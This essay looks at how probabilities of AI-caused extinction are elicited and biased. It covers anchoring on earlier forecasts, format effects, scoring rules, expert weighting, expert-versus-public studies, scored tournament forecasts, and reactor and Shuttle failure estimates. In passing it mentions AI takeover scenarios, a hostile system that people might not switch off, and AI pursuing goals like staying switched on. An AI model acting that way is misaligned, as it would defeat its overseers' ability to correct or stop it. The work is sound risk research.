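The 2022 tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A critic pointed out that four of the seven were 5%, and that the domain experts' median ended up close to that figure. On this view, the experts were reluctant to move far from what seemed to be the standard answer.

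The medians only partly support this objection. Both groups had access to the same list, but before any discussion the domain experts privately gave 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. By the end the medians were 3% and 0.38%, so the experts finished further from 5% than they started. The list clearly didn't determine the answers, but it could still have raised both groups' estimates, and only a comparison group without the list could rule that out.

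It may also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the most alarmist position available and had not wanted to seem more extreme.

Earlier forecasts are also evidence, unlike a random number from a spun wheel, but four forecasts based on the same arguments are little better evidence than one. When one expert in the tournament based a forecast on the figure in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's belief was an opinion, not evidence.

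AI Impacts' polls may contain an example of a low anchor. Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. In it, respondents read that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction, and a reader suggested that this number had lowered their estimates. The average respondent had started at 24%, so the experts' 5% was a reason to worry less.

The drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million was larger than the tournament's organisers had expected. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's own participants less. Most of the domain experts had already formed considered views on the subject, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the educated public is.

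The reply is plausible but gives no figure for how much less. The critic answered that a factor of several hundred thousand is large enough for the effect to differ between the groups, and imagined a format that lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten thousandfold. The superforecasters would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the domain experts from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, which would put the experts slightly below the superforecasters instead of well above them. These factors are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones.

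### Changing how people form the estimate

A simple remedy for anchoring is to consider the opposite, which means listing reasons why a suggested number might be wrong before giving an estimate. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. The valuations followed the suggested price, but much less so when the experts were first asked why that price might be wrong. An AI researcher who has just read "5%" could likewise write down reasons why the risk might be far lower or far higher. The method counteracts the effect of a particular number, but would be little help to someone who has no sense of what 1 in 100,000 means.

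When people give a range they are 80% sure contains the truth, they usually make it too narrow. Splitting the question in two can help. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman asked participants separately for a number with a 90% chance of being below the truth and one with a 90% chance of being above it. The resulting ranges were somewhat less overconfident. Thinking about each end may bring different facts to mind.

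Practice with feedback appears to improve calibration more generally. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reviews the research and supports the view that people can become much better calibrated in a short time. The grantmaker also commissioned a training game for its staff. In the forecasting tournaments behind *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The tournament questions were about political and economic events whose outcomes were soon known. Few such events have probabilities near 1 in a million, so a forecaster can train on these questions for years without learning to judge very rare events.

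### Paying for accuracy

Payment encourages people to think harder, provided the payment rule rewards honesty. A proper scoring rule is one under which people do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. A common rule charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. For a person whose real belief is q,

average penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

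The second term does not depend on the answer, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

The formula also shows why such payments do little to encourage accurate estimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose the largest possible penalty is $1,000. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% but says 70% loses an extra $40 on average. One who believes it is 1 in 30 million but says 2% loses an extra 40 cents on average, even though the stated figure is 600,000 times too high. At these stakes, a forecaster has almost no financial reason to work out whether a risk is 2% or far lower.

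Nobody could also collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, discuss rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's judgments instead. Rodriguez and Harris describe a test of this with 1,500 members of the public, who forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with rewards were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without.

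This method rewards people for matching a group even when the group is wrong. If superforecasters underestimate the risk of extinction because they have seen many false alarms, the forecasters who copy that error will earn the most. The tournament used the method for its long-run questions, but its headline estimates are participants' own beliefs, and participants were not paid for the accuracy of those.

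Nor does money remove every error. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune.

### Asking the same question in several ways

If an estimate depends on the format, researchers can use several formats and report how far the answers differ. Combining the answers is difficult because the result depends on the kind of average used. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, because the smaller number barely affects it. The geometric mean, which treats ratios equally, is about 1 in 39,000, almost 400 times lower. A single combined figure would therefore hide most of what the different formats showed. It's more useful to show respondents both of their answers and ask which they stand by, if either.

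A better way to choose a format is to test it on rare events with known frequencies. Researchers can ask one group for the chance of death by lightning or by a falling refrigerator as a percentage, ask another for it as 1 in X, and see which group comes closer to the true figure. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024. Some formats were producing more accurate answers, but Karger warned that these results came from only a few hundred people and might not hold up.

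Even if one procedure clearly worked best for lightning deaths, the result might not carry over to AI extinction, which has no base rate. Karger proposes closing this gap in steps, for instance by asking about the chance of death by lightning fifty years from now, for which past data are less relevant but still useful. Testing procedures on specialists is also expensive. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, reviewed methods for turning experts' knowledge into probabilities for statistical models. They concluded that the methods' practical value is extremely difficult and costly to evaluate, partly because a proper test needs many senior experts.

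### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights each expert's answers without changing them. Experts first answer test questions from their field to which the organiser knows the answers. For each quantity they give three values: one with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions the truth should fall below the lowest value about once, above the highest about once, and about nine times in each of the two gaps between. An expert whose ranges miss the truth 12 times in 20 is badly overconfident and receives almost no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges receive more weight, because a very wide range is likely to contain the truth but gives little information.

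In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method. They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest, and the weighted combinations generally did better than simple averages. Conservation biologists have also made important advances in structured procedures for questioning experts, according to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.

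For AI risk, the difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the real one. The tournament supplies some candidates, since 38 of its short-run questions had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall, which would give them equal weight. On AI progress the domain experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores AI systems actually reached on three benchmarks:

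| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Multiplying the figures in each column gives 2.3% for the domain experts and 0.13% for the superforecasters, so weighting the groups by these three questions alone would count the domain experts about 17 times as heavily. That is too much, because all three benchmarks measure the progress of language models, and a forecaster who misjudged one would probably misjudge the others. The calculation also uses group figures, whereas Cooke's method scores individuals.

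Weighting changes the extinction estimate only modestly. The groups' medians of 3% and 0.38% average 1.7% with equal weights and 2.9% with weights of 17 to 1 in favor of the higher median. Tournament participants who were more worried about AI made short-run forecasts similar to those of less worried participants, so test questions may not distinguish the two camps well. Weighting also cannot move the average outside the range of the original answers. If asking for percentages inflated both groups' estimates a thousandfold, it would inflate the weighted average a thousandfold too.

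## Whether experts are less biased than the public

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public, but the estimates that reach governments and donors come from AI researchers, AI-risk specialists and superforecasters. Knowledge of a subject might protect people from bias, since experts can recall more than recent news and may notice when a number makes no sense. It might instead only make people more confident in a biased answer. Psychologists have compared experts with the public since the 1970s, mostly on other dangers, but a few recent studies cover AI.

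### Comparisons on other dangers

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein made the best-known comparison in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Three groups of lay people and a group of experts rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts considered it much less risky. The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, but the lay ratings only moderately. Lay people gave high ratings to hazards they dreaded and thought likely to kill if anything went wrong.

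However, the two groups may have been answering different questions. The experts apparently took "risk" to mean deaths per year. A League member could know that nuclear power kills few people in a normal year and still rate it very risky because of what might happen in a bad one. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous.

Experts also make some of the same mistakes as everyone else. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to that category. Another group saw the diagram without three branches that accounted for a further 39% of failures. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it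 only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Seven well-calibrated engineers with independent errors would all miss only once in 128 tries on average. But all seven judged the same embankment, so one shared mistake could explain much of the result.

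Slovic and colleagues conclude that relying on memory can affect experts and the public in opposite ways. It can make the public more afraid of accidents that are easy to picture, and it can lead experts to overlook system failures that don't come readily to mind. An AI researcher who works through a list of familiar dangers could underestimate the total risk in the same way the mechanics did.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts and lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) explain the main criticisms of these studies in *Aviation Risk Perception*. Most of the studies never checked answers against the true figures. None matched the experts and lay people on age, sex, education or culture, all of which are related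 to how people judge risk. In a later study of the millennium bug, for example, 93% of the computer experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the public. Any difference in how much the two groups worried about the bug could come from sex or education rather than knowledge of computers.

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared underwriters' and university students' estimates of how often people die from various causes. The underwriters were slightly more accurate on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from a given condition and underestimated how much more likely some causes of death were than others, but they ranked the causes by likelihood quite well. If this applies to AI, experts' rankings of risks may deserve more trust than their percentages.

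Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military schools, although the pilots were about eleven years older. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the pilots' ratings more closely matched how often the incidents happened. The trainees rated some rare incidents much higher than the pilots did, such as lightning strikes (69 against 49). But pilots with more flying hours chose riskier options in imaginary scenarios, possibly because they had become overconfident.

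### What experts need in order to learn

The pilots had good opportunities to learn, because after each accident a committee investigates and sends every unit a report on the causes, which the pilots discuss. Thomson and colleagues use a framework by Bolger and Wright, in which professionals judge well when a task resembles their daily work and their field supplies good data and feedback. Weather forecasters, for instance, soon find out whether their forecasts were right. If a task has neither advantage, there is no reason to expect professionals to do better than people without experience.

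Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe comes close to that situation. AI researchers build and test systems, which is a different task. AI-risk specialists do study catastrophe, but they have had no outcomes to check their estimates against. Investigations of smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could partly make up for this, as accident reports do for pilots. However, pilots can learn from a report on a hydraulic failure because the chance of such a failure stays about the same for years. AI systems change within months, so a lesson from one incident may be out of date before the next.

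Judges and prosecutors have plenty of practice at sentencing, but nobody can tell them afterwards what the right sentence was. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) found that experienced legal professionals chose sentences closer to a demand they had been shown, even when they knew it was random and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice. Expertise and experience did not reduce this effect, known as anchoring. Since these professionals were doing their own job, the result suggests that AI-risk specialists could make the same error, however often they have stated a probability.

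### Experts who worry less and experts who worry more

Whether experts worry about AI more or less than the public depends on which experts researchers ask. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The academics generally rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

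AI-risk specialists, by contrast, give higher estimates than the public. Their median in February 2026 was 25%, while college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament gave 2% for extinction through AI, although the two questions differed. A writer could therefore describe experts as calmer or more alarmed than the public, depending on which group of experts they chose.

Neither gap shows who is biased, because nobody knows the right answers. Rowe and Wright's criticism also applies here. Academics who work on AI are likely to differ from the public in education and sex as well as in knowledge, and their careers depend on the technology.

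### The Harvard audience

A more direct test is to give experts and newcomers the same material and measure how far each group's estimates move. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 gave usable answers both before and after.

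Everyone chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated changes from the midpoints. Afterwards, attendees also said how much they had already heard or read about the arguments that advanced AI could be an existential risk. One person answered "nothing at all". The rest divided as follows:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
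|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 4-point fall among the self-described experts comes from two people. If each had dropped by one range in the middle of the scale, the group's average would have fallen by that amount. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, both people would go down one time in four, which is the p-value of 0.25 that Kestin and Soares report. The data are therefore not evidence that the event made experts less worried.

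The experts seem to have reacted less than the newcomers. If each expert had the newcomers' 60% chance of moving up, the probability that none of ten would do so is about 1 in 10,000. The evidence that the experts reacted less than people who already knew "a great deal" is much weaker. Those people had a 22% chance of moving up, and at that rate there is about an 8% chance that none of ten would.

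It is unclear who these ten people were. They rated their own familiarity with the arguments for AI risk, so an "expert" could be a dedicated reader with no training in machine learning. They also gave these ratings after the event, when newcomers whose views had just changed may have been more willing to say they had known little beforehand.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was already in the 40–60% range. The self-described experts' initial estimates were not noticeably lower than everyone else's. These experts were therefore very different from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate was 5%, and their reactions may be weak evidence of how those researchers would have responded.

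Even if the pattern holds in larger groups, it need not mean that newcomers are more biased. People who have heard an argument many times have no reason to change their estimates when they hear it again, but for newcomers it is new evidence, and a rise of 12 points could be a reasonable response. The rise could also come from a persuasive speaker or social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a second event at which an equally skilled speaker argued that the risk is low.

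### AI experts who read safety texts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran an experiment with people who had more clearly earned the name of expert. He emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning or published on it, and 111 answered. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI-safety researchers. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random:

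- an explanation of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell
- an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk, for comparison

Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any text.

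The experiment was too small to show that experts resist vivid writing better than the public does. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. An experiment with groups of that size would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The vivid stories that raised concern among the public did so by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, so Field would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size among experts.

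Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the dangers. The safety researchers, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship programme, were both familiar with the terms and very worried, which would produce part of the correlation even if learning about the research had changed nobody's mind.

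Experts who don't change their minds may already know the arguments, or their opinions may be fixed. Some of Field's respondents gave reasons for rejecting what they had read. One objected to extending a trend line because the same method would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. This objection sounds informed, but people with fixed opinions can usually find reasons too. Either explanation would also fit the 2022 tournament, in which months of discussion reduced the gap between the domain experts' and superforecasters' medians only from twelvefold to eightfold.

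An experiment could distinguish knowledgeable experts from those with fixed opinions by giving them strong and weak new evidence on both sides of the AI risk debate. Knowledgeable experts should respond to the strong evidence in either direction and ignore the weak. Those with fixed opinions would ignore all of it, or accept only the evidence that supported their views.

### Who becomes an expert and who answers

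Two groups of experts can give different estimates even if nobody in either group has a cognitive bias, because people choose careers partly based on what they already believe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI researchers think the risk is 2% and the other 100 think it is 30%. If one in 100 of the less worried group and one in five of the more worried group move into AI-risk research, the new field has 9 people who think the risk is 2% and 20 who think it is 30%. The median estimate is then 30% in the new field, compared with 2% among the original 1,000 researchers, although no one has changed their estimate.

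The same process can lower other groups' estimates. Kestin and Soares note that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates, since people who expect a technology to kill everyone are less likely to make a career of building it. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on short-run questions, where the safest forecast is often that little will change, so the selection may favour people who tend to doubt drastic change.

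Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. About one in ten of the people invited answered Field's survey and the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. If a quarter of AI researchers were very worried about AI, and 20% of them replied compared with 7% of the rest, worried researchers would make up almost half of the respondents. Nobody knows whether response rates differ like this, and sceptics annoyed by talk of extinction might be just as keen to reply.

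The tournament offers some evidence of selection, since 42% of its domain experts but only 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Critics have suggested that this difference in background explains part of the difference in estimates.

The two percentages are inconclusive. They cover experts on every risk in the tournament, including nuclear war and pandemics, so they don't give the share among the AI experts. Some people may have become worried through the meetups, and others may have gone because they were already worried. A shared background also doesn't make an estimate wrong, since a community can form around a correct argument as easily as a mistaken one. But it does make agreement among the domain experts weaker evidence than the same agreement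 among people who reached their views separately. Comparing the estimates of AI experts who had and had not attended such meetups would at least show how closely attendance and estimates are related.

### Forecasts that have been scored

The tournament's short-run questions can be used to test accuracy regardless of who the forecasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and that both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

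This is the best evidence that these groups are more accurate than the public, although effort probably explains part of the gap. Tournament participants worked on their forecasts from June to October 2022 and were rewarded for accuracy, whereas the public answered a survey. Individual forecasters in the tournament were still not very accurate, as they failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue.

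Both groups expected too little progress in AI. Both were asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and domain experts at 8.6%. Under the squared penalty described earlier, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst, the superforecasters' answer scores 0.95 and the domain experts' 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. On average across this question and the three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%.

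Forecasts about climate technology went wrong in the opposite direction:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about new technology, as well as knowledge of AI. However, different specialists may have answered the two sets of questions.

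The institute tested whether forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions correlated with their views of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about existential catastrophe as the least accurate. These results don't show that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger.

Part of the reason is that progress is only one component of the risk, as in the five-step takeover story. Suppose a superforecaster thinks very capable AI has a 40% chance of arriving, and that extinction has a 1% chance if it arrives and none if it doesn't. The total risk is then 0.4%. If the olympiad result convinces the superforecaster that such AI is certain to arrive, the total rises only to 1%. When the tournament's superforecasters had to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100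 was still only about 1%, below the 3% that the domain experts gave without that assumption. Doubts about progress therefore explain some of the superforecasters' low estimates, but they also doubted that capable AI would lead to extinction.

That step raises questions about how companies and governments would respond, whether people could switch off a hostile system, and what it would take to kill everyone. Knowing how fast benchmark scores rise does little to answer them, and the superforecasters' experience with politics and conflict might help more.

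The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the domain experts' forecast by nine to one under Bayes' rule, but this question too is about what AI can do. The institute will also score forecasts about pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons, which might show whether either group tends to overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of disasters.

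## How failure rates were estimated for nuclear power, spaceflight and gene technology

Like today's experts on AI risk, the engineers who built the first nuclear power stations and the Space Shuttle had to estimate the probability of disasters that had never happened. Both technologies later had serious accidents, so the early estimates can be compared with the accident record. The biologists who began combining genes from different species in the 1970s and the physicists who built large particle colliders faced the same problem, but the catastrophes people feared from their work have not occurred.

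### Multiplying the failure rates of parts

The first estimates of how likely reactor accidents were came from expert opinion. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to put the probability of a major accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. A government laboratory had estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people.

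Fault-tree analysis, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed by 1971, gave engineers a way to calculate the probability of an accident. Engineers start with an unwanted event, such as a failure of the backup cooling, and work backwards to the broken parts that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have base rates, even if no reactor has ever melted down. When several parts must all fail to cause the event, engineers multiply the probabilities. When any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate if they are small.

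Suppose the backup cooling fails if two pumps both fail or if a valve sticks. In this invented example, each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000:

probability that the cooling fails = (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/1,000 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

Engineers then use an event tree, which works forwards from a first failure. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the backup fails 1 time in 900, the fuel melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years.

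In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that its reactors had three major subsystems and each would fail only once in a hundred years (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently. If a flood disables both pumps 1 time in 500, the probability that the cooling fails rises from 0.0011 to 0.0031. Engineers call the failure of several parts from a single cause a common-cause failure. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

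### The 1975 estimate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full calculation of failure rates for commercial reactors, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 that spent three years and four million dollars examining thousands of accident paths in American water-cooled reactors. They estimated that a reactor's core, which contains its fuel, would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They expected 100 reactors to be running by 1980, which would make the chance of a core melt somewhere in the United States 1 in 200 each year.

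American reactors of this type had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, too short a record to test the estimate. The chance of no melt in that time is 99% if the true rate is 1 in 20,000, but it is still 82% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that nobody could prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

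The team also predicted that most core melts would kill nobody. They calculated a one-in-a-million chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people in a given year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. According to a history published by the NRC, some officials had wanted to use such comparisons to prove that reactors were safe, and the summary presented its low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

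After strong criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC appointed outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published the reviewers' findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC reported that the reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Some engineers thought the study was too pessimistic. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, less than four times too low.

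### Core melts since 1975

How well the estimate has held up depends on which accidents are counted. The counts below include accidents up to 2011, some from before 1975.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, including test reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,309 reactor-years |
| Raju, counting three reactors at Fukushima | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
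| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Commercial reactors in the United States only | 1 | 3,731 | 3,731 |
| 1975 estimate | – | – | 20,000 |

The first row comes from a list by the physicist Thomas Cochran, published in the *New York Times* and reproduced in *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (Fuller, 2011). Raju left out experimental reactors, as did Rose and Sweeting (2016) in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, but their lists share only three accidents: Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Raju adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, while Rose and Sweeting add one at Dumfries in Scotland. Counting all seven accidents gives one core melt per 2,200 reactor-years.

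Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute operating years to the total. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju's method is better for estimating how often an individual reactor melts down, while counting Fukushima once is better for estimating how often disasters occur and for any statistical test that assumes accidents are independent.

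All the worldwide counts put the rate of core melts at 5 to 15 times the one in 20,000 reactor-years that Rasmussen's team estimated in 1975. Rose and Sweeting counted only four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, but their 95% confidence interval, from one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, still excludes the 1975 estimate. If that estimate were correct, the chance of four or more core melts in that many reactor-years would be about 0.7%.

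However, Rasmussen's team estimated the risk from American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The American record fits the estimate much better. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was a 17% chance of at least one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island alone does not show that the estimate was wrong.

Choosing the reference class (the past cases treated as comparable) is therefore part of the dispute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that people often respond to an accident abroad by saying that "we" build or operate our reactors differently. This may be true, but every accident has some unusual feature. Someone who excludes each accident for that reason is left with no accidents and very few reactor-years, a record consistent with almost any failure rate.

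Manufacturers of newer reactors give even lower estimates. Raju cites one core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for the French EPR and one in 2 million for the American AP1000. He concludes that the accident record rules out such figures, even if safety has improved exponentially. But no EPR or AP1000 was operating when his data ended in 2012, so his evidence casts more doubt on how the estimates are calculated than on the safety of those designs.

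### How two accidents changed opinion and policy

A cooling malfunction and human error melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Most researchers think the health effects were very small, but the accident set off protests around the world, and regulators required American plants to improve their equipment and operation.

Raising one's estimate after the accident was reasonable. It happened less than four years after the *Reactor Safety Study*, and between 50 and 100 American reactors were operating during that period. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of a core melt in that time was only 1–2%. At 1 in 2,000, it would have been about nine times as high, so by Bayes' rule the accident raised the odds of the higher rate over the lower one about ninefold. The harm to the public, however, was close to what Rasmussen's team had expected from a typical core melt.

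The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of the Rasmussen team's study, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Earlier safety work had concentrated on the bursting of the largest pipes, but the team had given more weight to small leaks and human error. The accident began with a small leak that operators misunderstood.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* describes how Fukushima led to calls for sweeping reforms and a collapse in public acceptance of nuclear power. Germany decided to close all its reactors. According to the American Geosciences Institute, US senators held a hearing in August 2011 on the safety changes that an NRC task force had recommended.

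If only the number of core melts matters, this was a strong reaction to weak evidence. Fukushima raised Rose and Sweeting's count from three to four, which raises the rate by about 30%, from about one in 4,800 reactor-years to one in 3,700. Fukushima matters more if accidents are measured by their cost. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage. The average damage per accident is therefore about two and a half times what it would be without Fukushima.

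Wheatley and colleagues also found that accidents costing more than 20 million dollars had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. Someone judging from memories of Fukushima might have thought they had become more frequent. But before 2011, it would have been hard to predict from the falling accident rate how expensive the next accident could be.

People can also easily read too much into a period without accidents. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 443 reactors would have a 30% chance of going ten years without a core melt.

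### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the probability of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

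Before the accident, a range safety officer had looked at earlier rocket launches and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the 1 in 25 figure included the first flights of new designs. He accepted that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two booster rockets, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

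NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people. They argued that the success rate of a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Managers also pointed to the Shuttle's earlier flights, all of which had returned safely. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger* would succeed. At the managers' rate, 24 successes were almost certain. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3.

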